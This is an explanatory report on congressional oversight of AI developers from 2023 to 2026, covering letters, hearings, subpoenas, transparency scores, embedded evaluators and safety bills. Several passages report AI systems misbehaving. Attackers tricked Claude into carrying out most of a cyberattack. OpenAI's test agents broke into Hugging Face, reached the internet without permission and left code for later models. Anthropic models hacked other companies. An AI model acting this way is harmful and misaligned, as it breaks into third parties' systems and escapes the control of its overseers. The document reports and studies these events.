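Hawley's deadline for Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap passed in October 2025 without a public answer from any of them. A member of Congress can then write again, publish whatever the companies did send, ask a regulator to take up the matter, invite an executive to testify, or seek a subpoena. Any member can do the first three, but only the majority party schedules official hearings, and only a committee, or a chair acting for it, can issue a subpoena.

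### Steps open to every member

A second letter takes little effort and lets a member of Congress ask about gaps in the first reply, as Warren and Trahan did with OpenAI in 2024. It works if the company cares how the exchange looks, but a company that has decided to disclose no more loses little by ignoring a second letter.

Publishing the exchange adds pressure because outsiders can then check the reply. The Brennan Center could rate so many companies' election promises largely because Warner had posted their letters. Blumenthal and Hawley could have said in one line of a press release whether Meta ever answered them about the LLaMA leak.

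A member can also pass the matter to a regulator that can compel answers, as Schiff and Padilla did with the FTC over chatbots and children, but the member then loses control of the questions and the timing. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, took a similar approach in September 2026, asking Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information for assessing the risks of OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Like a letter, that request depended on OpenAI's consent.

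### The invitation to Anthropic's chief executive

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into several. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people stepped in mainly for the important decisions. IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports that the hackers had persuaded Claude it was doing defensive work for legitimate companies.

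Thirteen days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Dario Amodei to testify on 17 December and to confirm within a week. The committee's chair and two subcommittee chairs, all Republicans, signed the letter. The letter was a request and did not mention a subpoena, although the headline of Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) could suggest a summons. In *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), the committee asked only for "representatives from each company".

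Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, in place of Amodei. It is unclear whether Amodei declined or the committee was content with Graham from the start. Graham was arguably the better witness on how the attack worked, but a chief executive can publicly commit a company to something, which a department head usually can't. The committee did not press much afterwards. Its printed record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), lists one written question for Graham, from the Virginia Democrat James Walkinshaw, and none from the chairs who had invited Amodei.

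There is a decent case for treating Anthropic gently. The committee knew about the attack because the company had published a report on it. A company that hides a similar incident isn't invited to testify, so a harsh hearing would have given other developers a reason to keep quiet. Meta had been less cooperative in September, when it sent nobody to Hawley's hearing.

Congress can also get answers without compulsion through closed briefings. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic and OpenAI briefed House members privately in 2026, and that Graham helped lead one of the sessions. Members can ask about secrets in these briefings, but they get no public record to hold the company to.

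### Subpoenas went to the same companies over speech

No congressional committee is known to have subpoenaed a leading AI developer over the safety of its models from 2023 to 2025. Jim Jordan's House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed several of them in 2025, but over foreign speech rules. When it subpoenaed OpenAI that November, the committee cited ChatGPT's status as a "very large online platform" under the European Union's Digital Services Act, according to MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025).

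It is hard to prove from committees' own lists that no committee issued a safety subpoena. The House Judiciary Committee's *Letters*, for example, omits the November subpoena to OpenAI, which the committee announced at the time. A committee could also have kept a subpoena confidential, though chairs usually want the public to know when they subpoena famous companies.

The House Judiciary Committee said that by March 2026 Jordan's subpoenas to ten companies, including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, had produced thousands of internal documents and messages. It did not say how many came from each company. The committee also argued that subpoenas let companies hand over material without interference from foreign governments. The same reasoning could apply to safety information, since a developer that has promised confidentiality to a customer or testing partner may be willing to disclose something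 but unable to do so without the legal cover of a subpoena.

### Pressure in the other direction

On 13 March 2025 Jordan wrote to 16 companies about alleged pressure from the Biden administration to censor AI. He asked for all their documents and communications with the administration about moderating or suppressing content, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* called these requests subpoenas, but the committee lists them as letters. A week earlier Jordan had subpoenaed Alphabet, Google's parent company, on the closely related subject of the Biden administration and censorship.

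Jordan's letters went to Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. These are the 16 companies that had made the voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Musk's xAI, which had not made them, got no letter. One of the commitments was to prioritise research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and Engadget reported that Jordan wanted messages about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination".

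Congress therefore made opposite complaints to the companies about some of the same promises. Warner wrote to ten of these 16 companies in August 2023, asking them to promise more. Nineteen months later, Jordan treated their dealings with the White House as possible evidence of collusion. A lawyer advising one of them would probably recommend putting less in writing to any government, which would also make later safety inquiries harder.

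If officials had threatened companies to make their chatbots avoid lawful opinions, Congress would have good reason to find out, so Jordan's letters are not wrong in principle. But the same set of commitments covered both bias research and tests for biological weapons, and a broad demand about the research may discourage cooperation on the tests.

### Who could compel before and after January 2025

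Republicans have controlled the House since January 2023, so Jordan and the other House chairs could issue subpoenas throughout the period. When Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, Democrats, who had signed most of the safety letters of 2023 and 2024, lost the committee chairs and could no longer call a hearing or put a subpoena to a vote.

| Senator | 2023–2024 | From January 2025 |
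|---|---|---|
| Durbin (Democrat) | Chair, Judiciary | Ranking member |
| Grassley (Republican) | Ranking member, Budget | Chair, Judiciary |
| Cantwell (Democrat) | Chair, Commerce | Ranking member |
| Cruz (Republican) | Ranking member, Commerce | Chair |
| Blumenthal (Democrat) | Chair, Judiciary subcommittee on technology | No chair |
| Hawley (Republican) | Ranking member, same subcommittee | Chair, Judiciary subcommittee on crime |

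Blumenthal lost more power than the table shows. In 2023 and 2024 he also chaired the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, and as chair he could have subpoenaed OpenAI or Meta on his own authority. He ran his AI inquiries through the technology subcommittee instead.

Grassley and Hawley, two Republicans who had often criticised AI companies, gained influence, since Grassley could now put a subpoena to the Judiciary Committee and Hawley could hold hearings. The new Commerce chair, however, opposed much of the safety agenda. Judiciary could still agree on a bipartisan subpoena, especially over children's safety. In November 2023 its leaders had subpoenaed the chief executives of Discord, Snap and X to testify about the sexual exploitation of children online.

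### Reasons for holding back

Chairs who could have subpoenaed an AI company over safety do not appear to have explained why they didn't. Members of the minority lacked that power, as Stanciuc (2026) points out about House Democrats in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, but that doesn't explain why the Democratic chairs of 2023 and 2024 did not use it.

Those chairs probably did not seek subpoenas because the companies cooperated just enough. Altman came when invited, Kwon answered early, and most of the Munich signatories wrote back. A chair who wants colleagues to vote for a subpoena has to argue that voluntary requests have failed, which is harder when a company has sent a ten-page letter, even one that avoids half the questions.

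Republican leaders also preferred light regulation. According to Stanciuc, Altman told Congress in June 2026 to fund AI testing instead of requiring approval for models, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called their meeting productive and described a light-touch framework. Two months later, Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar and 18 other Democrats had asked Johnson, against his stated preference, to schedule open hearings where the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath.

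In the House, a lack of subpoena power does not explain much about what happens when a company does not answer. On 15 December 2025, Jordan and two colleagues wrote to eight health insurers about fraud. The committee's list shows letters to the same eight about a subpoena on 9 February 2026, eight weeks later.

### Casar's 23 questions to OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave lawmakers a much stronger reason to insist on answers than any earlier AI incident. On 10 August, Rep. Greg Casar and 28 colleagues sent Altman 23 numbered questions, due on 24 August, and asked OpenAI to release its logs of the incident publicly (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus and is a minority member of the House Oversight Committee. The letter is one of the most precise that any member has sent to an AI company. The lawmakers asked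 for dates and counts, and quoted OpenAI's own policies. In question 15, for example, they asked about every case in which a model had left notes or code for later models to find.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. It referred Casar to a conference presentation, a blog post, and reports by METR, the research group Redwood, Hugging Face and the security firm JFrog. Two days later, Casar (2026) wrote back, calling the reply "insufficient" and listing nine subjects that OpenAI had left open. The grades below follow his list. The grade for question 6 also draws on a later letter, and the grade for question 7 on Democracy Now!'s *El congresista estadounidense Greg Casar critica a OpenAI por ocultar información* (2026).

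| Request | Reply | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Release the logs | Not released | No answer |
| 1. What data did the models take and keep? | Nothing on where stolen data and credentials went | No answer |
| 4. How often did models reach the internet without permission? | A footnote on activity in May and June 2026; no count | No answer |
| 6. Had anyone warned OpenAI? | No mention of warnings by two employees | No answer |
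| 7. How will you prevent a repeat, and will you guarantee it? | Automatic shutdown in development; no guarantee | Promise; no answer on the guarantee |
| 8. When was monitoring disconnected in earlier tests? | Nothing | No answer |
| 11. How did you classify the models' risk, and were safeguards ready? | Nothing | No answer |
| 12. What were the models' instructions and scoring? | Outside reports that describe them without printing them | Restatement |
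| 13. How often did models used inside the company exceed their limits in the past year? | Nothing | No answer |
| 18. Have you found every unauthorised action? | Nothing; METR left open whether there was a wider pattern | No answer |
| 21. Did you tell law enforcement or any agency? | No agency named | No answer |

Casar had an interest in finding fault, and his list gives only the gaps. He did not list most of the other questions as unanswered, and the reports OpenAI cited cover some of them in detail. Those reports gave the public much new information, including that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July and that the tests had continued. But METR and OpenAI had published their accounts on 26 August, five days before OpenAI's reply, so the reply mostly repeated public material. Casar's questions may have added to the pressure for those reports,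 but several other lawmakers, the press and at least one state attorney general were also asking.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for withholding raw logs from the public, because they could contain working attack methods and other companies' data. Casar could have asked OpenAI to give the logs to a committee in confidence. Those reasons don't apply to question 13, which asked for a number, or question 11, which asked for a rating and a date.

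Casar mainly objected to the limits on the investigation OpenAI relied on. He wrote that outside investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the agents' first breach of OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May and the reported compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. A week later Blumenthal, citing the *New York Times*, also charged that OpenAI had limited what investigators could see, but he said it had allowed them data on only a single week.

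Rep. Greg Casar also wrote to Anthropic on 10 August, about three incidents in which its models had hacked other companies without its knowledge. He said in his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that Anthropic had failed to answer most of his questions fully. He published the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and gave both companies until 15 September to provide fuller answers.

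No public answer to that deadline has appeared. On 29 October Casar and 19 other Democrats sent OpenAI a third letter, with 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the letter cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives had replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. Question 6 in August had asked whether anyone inside the company had warned of such an incident. OpenAI's reply did not mention these warnings, and Casar's September list of gaps did not include the question. Reporters found the omission, and lawmakers could show it because the reply had been published.

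The third letter also asked what the three dismissed safety researchers had shared, and with whom. No reply to it appears to be public either. In 2024 OpenAI likewise answered the first letter, from Schatz and his colleagues, but did not publicly answer Warren and Trahan's follow-up. So far, OpenAI has stopped replying in public at the follow-up stage, when the questions are narrowest.

OpenAI did change some of its practices. By late October, according to the lawmakers, it had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. On the day of their third letter, it also announced that new monitors, run on a replay of the break-in, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The break-in alone is enough to explain both changes, so Casar's letters can be credited with a contribution at most.

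By then, Republicans with more power than Casar had opened their own inquiries. Ogles, the chair of a House subcommittee, and its ranking member had asked for a briefing. Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions due on 1 October and called its continued testing reckless (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He wrote as chair of a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The full committee's chair can issue a subpoena alone, but the committee is not known to have issued one. OpenAI's spokesman answered the senators' inquiries by pointing to the report the company had already published.

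State officials were the first to seek to compel answers from OpenAI. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over incidents involving its AI models. California's attorney general later did the same, as CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026).

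## Whether companies disclosed more over the period

Letters and testimony show only how a company answered Congress, but outside researchers have measured how open companies are with everyone else. In the longest-running measure, leading developers' average score rose sharply between 2023 and 2024, then fell by most of that amount in 2025. OpenAI and Meta, two of the companies senators questioned most, scored lower in 2025 than in 2023.

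### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by a team based at Stanford University, scores developers on how much they tell the public about their flagship model. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company earns a point for each one on which it discloses enough. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including tests for risks before release. The other 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as how the company enforces its usage rules and whether it publishes a whistleblower policy. The score measures only disclosure, so a company could earn points by describing poor safety work.

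The method changed with each edition:

- **2023.** For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the team searched for public information on ten developers, which could then dispute their scores. The average was 37 and the highest score was 54.
- **2024.** The team kept the same indicators but asked companies to write their own reports. Fourteen of 19 did, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), and the average rose to 58.
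- **2025.** Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, used 55 new indicators, adapted 36 from the old ones and kept nine unchanged. Only seven of 23 companies wrote reports, so the team compiled six more from public sources. The average fell to 40.69.

In 2024 a company could earn a point by publishing a fact for the first time in its report, and companies did so on 16.6 indicators on average, so much of that year's rise came from disclosures made for the index. Scoring was stricter in 2025. For example, earlier editions gave a point for almost any clear description of what a model could do, while the 2025 edition requires a list of the abilities the developer specifically trained into it.

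| Company | Letters, 2023–24 | 2023 score | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 5 | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 4 | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Amazon | 2 | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| IBM | 1 | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Mistral AI | 1 | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Writer | 0 | Not scored | 56 | 72 |

The letter counts cover Warner's mailings, the letter about LLaMA and the three letters that lawmakers sent to OpenAI in the summer of 2024. Some of the earlier scores are derived from the yearly changes that Wan and colleagues report. In one passage they give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 for 2025, but those scores are inconsistent with the yearly changes.

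The 2025 test was harder, so OpenAI's 14-point drop doesn't mean that it withdrew 14 facts. The companies' rankings are better evidence, since all of them faced the same indicators in a given year. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-last. Anthropic did not write its own report in 2025, which usually lowers a score, but it still scored 11 points higher than OpenAI.

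Some companies disclosed less over time. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. The GPT-4 System Card, which Altman had sent to Kennedy in 2023, described how staff and software caught users who broke the rules. The card for OpenAI's later model o3 contains much less about this. Meta published a technical report on Llama 2 but none on Llama 4.

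The scores were higher on some of the safety subjects that senators had asked about. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each earned 60 percent of the points for disclosing risks and 80 percent for disclosing the safeguards built into their models. Google earned 20 percent for risks and 40 percent for safeguards, and Meta earned 20 percent for risks and none for safeguards. But OpenAI earned none of the nine points on computing power and one of the 12 on how it gets its training data. The team had redefined most of these categories for 2025, so the scores don't show whether the companies became more or less open about safety.

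Companies also became more willing to admit they were withholding information. Anthropic calls the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators, and Google cites trade secrets and security. A plain refusal is more useful than Kwon's general statements to senators in 2024, because readers can see what is missing.

### The promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) uses public information to score the companies that made the voluntary commitments against a rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The top six, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each scored at least 60 percent. All six signed in July 2023, a year before Apple, so they had more time to act.

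The White House had not set up a way to monitor the commitments, and their wording was often vague. A low score can therefore mean either that a company did nothing or that it didn't publish what it did. The Brennan Center's ratings of election promises have the same weakness. The study is still more informative than OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 answers to Schatz about the commitments, but it gives each company only one score, so it can't show whether companies disclosed more over time.

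Companies published least about how they stop thieves from copying their models' weights. Wan and colleagues note that 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing on this by the end of 2024. The next year, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index, including OpenAI, described their measures, some for the first time because the index team had asked. Wan and colleagues argue that companies can give this much detail with little or no harm to security.

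### The AI Safety Index

An independent panel graded nine companies in July 2026 for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index has 37 indicators in six subjects, including information sharing. Unlike the transparency index, it also covers what companies do, so a lower overall grade doesn't necessarily mean less disclosure.

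| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ |

The top three companies each scored highest on information sharing and lowest on existential safety, where none got more than a D+. They were evidently better at describing their safety work than at preparing for the most serious dangers, so senators who ask only for a description are asking for what these companies do best.

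Disclosure also didn't stop companies from weakening or dropping their promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had done this with earlier commitments to pause development. Disclosure had improved in the December 2025 edition, when five companies answered the institute's survey for the first time, according to Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025).

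### What the scores can show about Congress

The best-known developers' scores on the transparency index rose only until May 2024, when the second edition came out. OpenAI received its most detailed letters that July and August, and its score was lower the next year. Writer received no letters and gained 16 points. IBM, which received one letter and testified alongside Altman in 2023, reached the highest score in the index's history.

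The evidence doesn't show that letters made companies more secretive. Senators wrote mostly to famous companies with many consumers, while IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses, which have reasons to ask how a supplier built its model. Wan and colleagues also note that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that competition discourages them from describing their computing power. Those pressures would have affected OpenAI and Meta whatever Congress did.

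None of these measures has a comparison group. Every large American developer knew that Congress was watching, so nobody can observe how the companies would have behaved without the hearings. Disclosure might have fallen further without them. The European Union's AI Act and new state laws also arrived in these years, while companies were revising their own voluntary policies. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that had not, but the code was too recent to have raised the 2025 scores. The more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

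Matching wording would be better evidence of influence. Google's latest safety framework includes the risk of harmful manipulation, which the EU code also lists, and Wan and colleagues treat this as a sign that the code had an effect. They report no similar match between a company's disclosures and a senator's question.

The companies that wrote reports in 2024 gave the index team many new facts, which senators rarely managed to get. The team had no more power to compel an answer than Warner, whose letters drew almost nothing new from OpenAI and Meta. But its indicators defined what counted as an answer, and it published each company's score next to its rivals'. This approach was less effective in 2025, when Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part.

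### Assessors inside the companies

In 2026 a few outside organisations began working inside AI companies, where they could see material that the companies had not disclosed in response to senators' letters. Until then, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

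Companies also controlled what testers published. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation.

After the break-in, the leaders of several companies promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman did so on 12 September. Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR staff had started work on those terms (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Three weeks later, METR published its first findings under this arrangement.

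METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which a senator could not have checked from the public report alone.

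Readers can't fully check it either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the removals and whether they affected its conclusions. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment, which is still better than relying on the company's.

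OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, with four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour by a model during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
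| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar faults | Six weeks from early December; no payment; no publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |

These arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

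Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the scheme because nobody had forced OpenAI to adopt it, but thought the company was retreating from Altman's pledge.

Congress deserves little of the credit for these arrangements. At hearings, Altman proposed compulsory independent audits to senators in 2023 and Toner asked for licensed auditors in 2024, but companies acted only after a serious incident. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) traces the arrangements to the pledges of September 2026. By then OpenAI was also answering, or declining to answer, questions from Casar, Hawley and Blumenthal, which may have added to the pressure.

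### Do the new sources answer the senators' old questions?

| Question from 2023–24 | What other routes had produced by early December 2026 | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests must an OpenAI model pass before release? (Kennedy) | Transluce will review some of the company's internal tests | Not yet |
| What copyrighted material does OpenAI train on, and what records does it keep? (Tillis) | One of 12 points on how it gets data | No |
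| Did Meta assess LLaMA's risks before releasing it? (Blumenthal and Hawley) | One of five points on risks, for the much later Llama 4 | No |
| How much computing does OpenAI devote to safety? (Schatz and colleagues) | No points on computing, including how the company divides it among teams | No |
| How does OpenAI protect its models from theft? (Schatz and colleagues) | A description detailed enough to earn a point | Partly |
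| Will OpenAI publish studies of the effects of models in use? (Schatz and colleagues) | A supplement to the system card for GPT-5, on mental health | Partly |
| Who can veto a release, and which products skipped review? (Warren and Trahan) | Not among the assessors' announced subjects | No |
| How many employees asked permission to report to the authorities? (Grassley) | An indicator on whether a company publishes a whistleblower policy, but no counts | No |

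A description of security measures doesn't settle Saunders's allegation that hundreds of engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's controls. The mental health supplement came after families had sued AI companies over suicides, so the 2024 letter is a poor explanation for it.

The assessors are studying how models behave, which outsiders could hardly do from a letter. Most of the unanswered questions are about who overruled whom, how much the company spent, and what happened to employees who complained. Assessors could learn some of this by talking to staff, but OpenAI's rules limit those conversations and what assessors may publish from them.

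Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A congressional committee could ask for those findings by name, as Hawley did with Meta's chatbot rules.

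## From hearings to law

Congress has passed no law that puts safety duties on frontier model developers, although two senators published a plan for one within four months of Altman's first testimony. Most of the main ideas in the bills before Congress in December 2026, including licences, outside audits and compulsory incident reports, came up at hearings in 2023. The binding rules came instead from a federal law on intimate images, statutes in three states and the European Union's AI Act.

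### The framework of September 2023

On 25 July 2023, a few days after seven companies made their voluntary commitments to the White House, Blumenthal and Hawley held another hearing. The witnesses were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Blumenthal complained that the commitments were unspecific and unenforceable, according to *The Future is Here* (2023), the law firm Crowell & Moring's account of the session.

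Amodei wanted tests and audits for powerful new systems, and more money for NIST to work out how to measure them. Bengio asked for licences, standards and independent audits, and for research on defences against AI that escapes control. Russell proposed "safety brakes" that would stop a system if it broke into other computers or copied itself, and wanted regulators to have the power to recall systems that broke the rules. All three supported making AI companies report product failures, as makers of medicines and vehicles already do. Three years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, and no federal AI law required the company to stop them or report the break-in.

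On 8 September the two senators published a framework for legislation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists its five pillars:

- licences, run by an independent oversight body;
- legal accountability for harm;
- national security, including export controls;
- transparency;
- protection for consumers and children.

The licensing pillar took up the idea Altman had proposed to senators in May. Companies that developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" would have to register, and the oversight body could audit them, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year.

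Four days later the senators questioned three more witnesses, whose answers showed how much the framework had left open. Brad Smith of Microsoft said a developer should need a licence to sell certain models, granted only after someone had certified the model as safe. When Ossoff asked where the threshold should be, Smith said many in the industry were still trying to work that out. He warned that if licences were too hard to get, only a few large companies would have them.

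William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, wanted the threshold to depend on a model's use, so that a medical tool would face stricter rules than software that controls a building's heating. That was close to IBM's position in May. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog told members of the Senate Judiciary Committee that he preferred clear prohibitions, because procedural rules often give an illusion of protection without stopping harmful conduct.

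The next day Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened his AI Insight Forums, nine closed meetings between senators and invited executives, researchers, trade unionists and campaigners that ran until December. Altman, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk attended the opening session, but Hawley refused to. Participants' written statements became public, but there was no public transcript, so nobody could later compare an executive's conduct with what he had said in the meetings.

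The forums led to a "roadmap" in May 2024 that contained no bill. In it, Schumer and three colleagues recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research and asked the Senate's committees to write the laws. Blumenthal and Hawley's detailed proposal did not appear by the end of 2023, and the two senators waited two years before putting compulsory testing into a bill.

Hawley and Blumenthal had one short bill ready, S. 1993, introduced in June 2023. It would have stopped AI companies from claiming the immunity that websites have for material their users post. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, and a single objection blocks such a request.

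### What the bills of 2025 would require

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 in the Senate on 29 September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days. Anyone developing a system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released such a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

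The bill is weaker than the licence Altman described in 2023, because a developer would have to take part in the tests but wouldn't have to pass them. The department would send the company a report on the risks it found, and the company could then release the model. The Secretary of Energy would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, possibly with licences. He would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

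The ban also covers only release outside the company, so it would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were running in OpenAI's own tests. But the duty to cooperate with the department might have exposed the risk earlier.

The threshold would be hard to change. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it and the president agreed. Until then, a developer that built an equally capable system with less computing power would fall outside the law.

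The bill went to the Commerce Committee, whose chair, Cruz, opposed government testing schemes. It was still waiting for a vote a year later, when Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, named three obstacles: most bills need 60 Senate votes, House Speaker Mike Johnson did not plan to act before the elections, and President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

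Grassley's whistleblower bill would require much less of companies. He introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Hawley and Schatz, all of whom had questioned Altman at his 2023 hearing or written to him since. Under the bill, staff could report a security flaw or a safety failure to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. If the company retaliated, they could win back their jobs and twice their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026).

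The bill has a House companion, H.R. 3460. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to bar companies from discouraging reports, as the SEC's rule does, and to protect people who go public after other channels fail. The bill would probably not have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, because the company accused them of sharing information with an outside organisation.

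Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee. Twenty-two groups sent that committee's chair, Bill Cassidy, a letter supporting the bill, according to Grassley's office. By June 2026 the committee had taken no recorded action on it. Nobody appears to have publicly argued against the bill, and the simplest explanation for the delay is that its sponsor didn't control the committee.

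Two more bills came out of the inquiries into children's safety. Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act of October 2025 would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to minors, require them to check users' ages, and make chatbots disclose that they are not human. The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for harm the systems cause. It addresses the question about liability that Durbin sent Altman in 2023. Neither bill is known to have had a floor vote in either chamber. The main dispute over the GUARD Act is whether checking everyone's age would do more harm than parental controls.

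### Three proposals in 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Trahan had co-signed Warren's August 2024 letter to OpenAI.

The draft would have preempted, or overridden, state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought it did too little about advanced AI. Industry and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The lawyer Charlie Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would override too many state laws (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026).

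On 23 July Obernolte introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as one of five cosponsors. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The July version would place heavier duties on bigger companies. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes three tiers.

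| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass through a yearly outside audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
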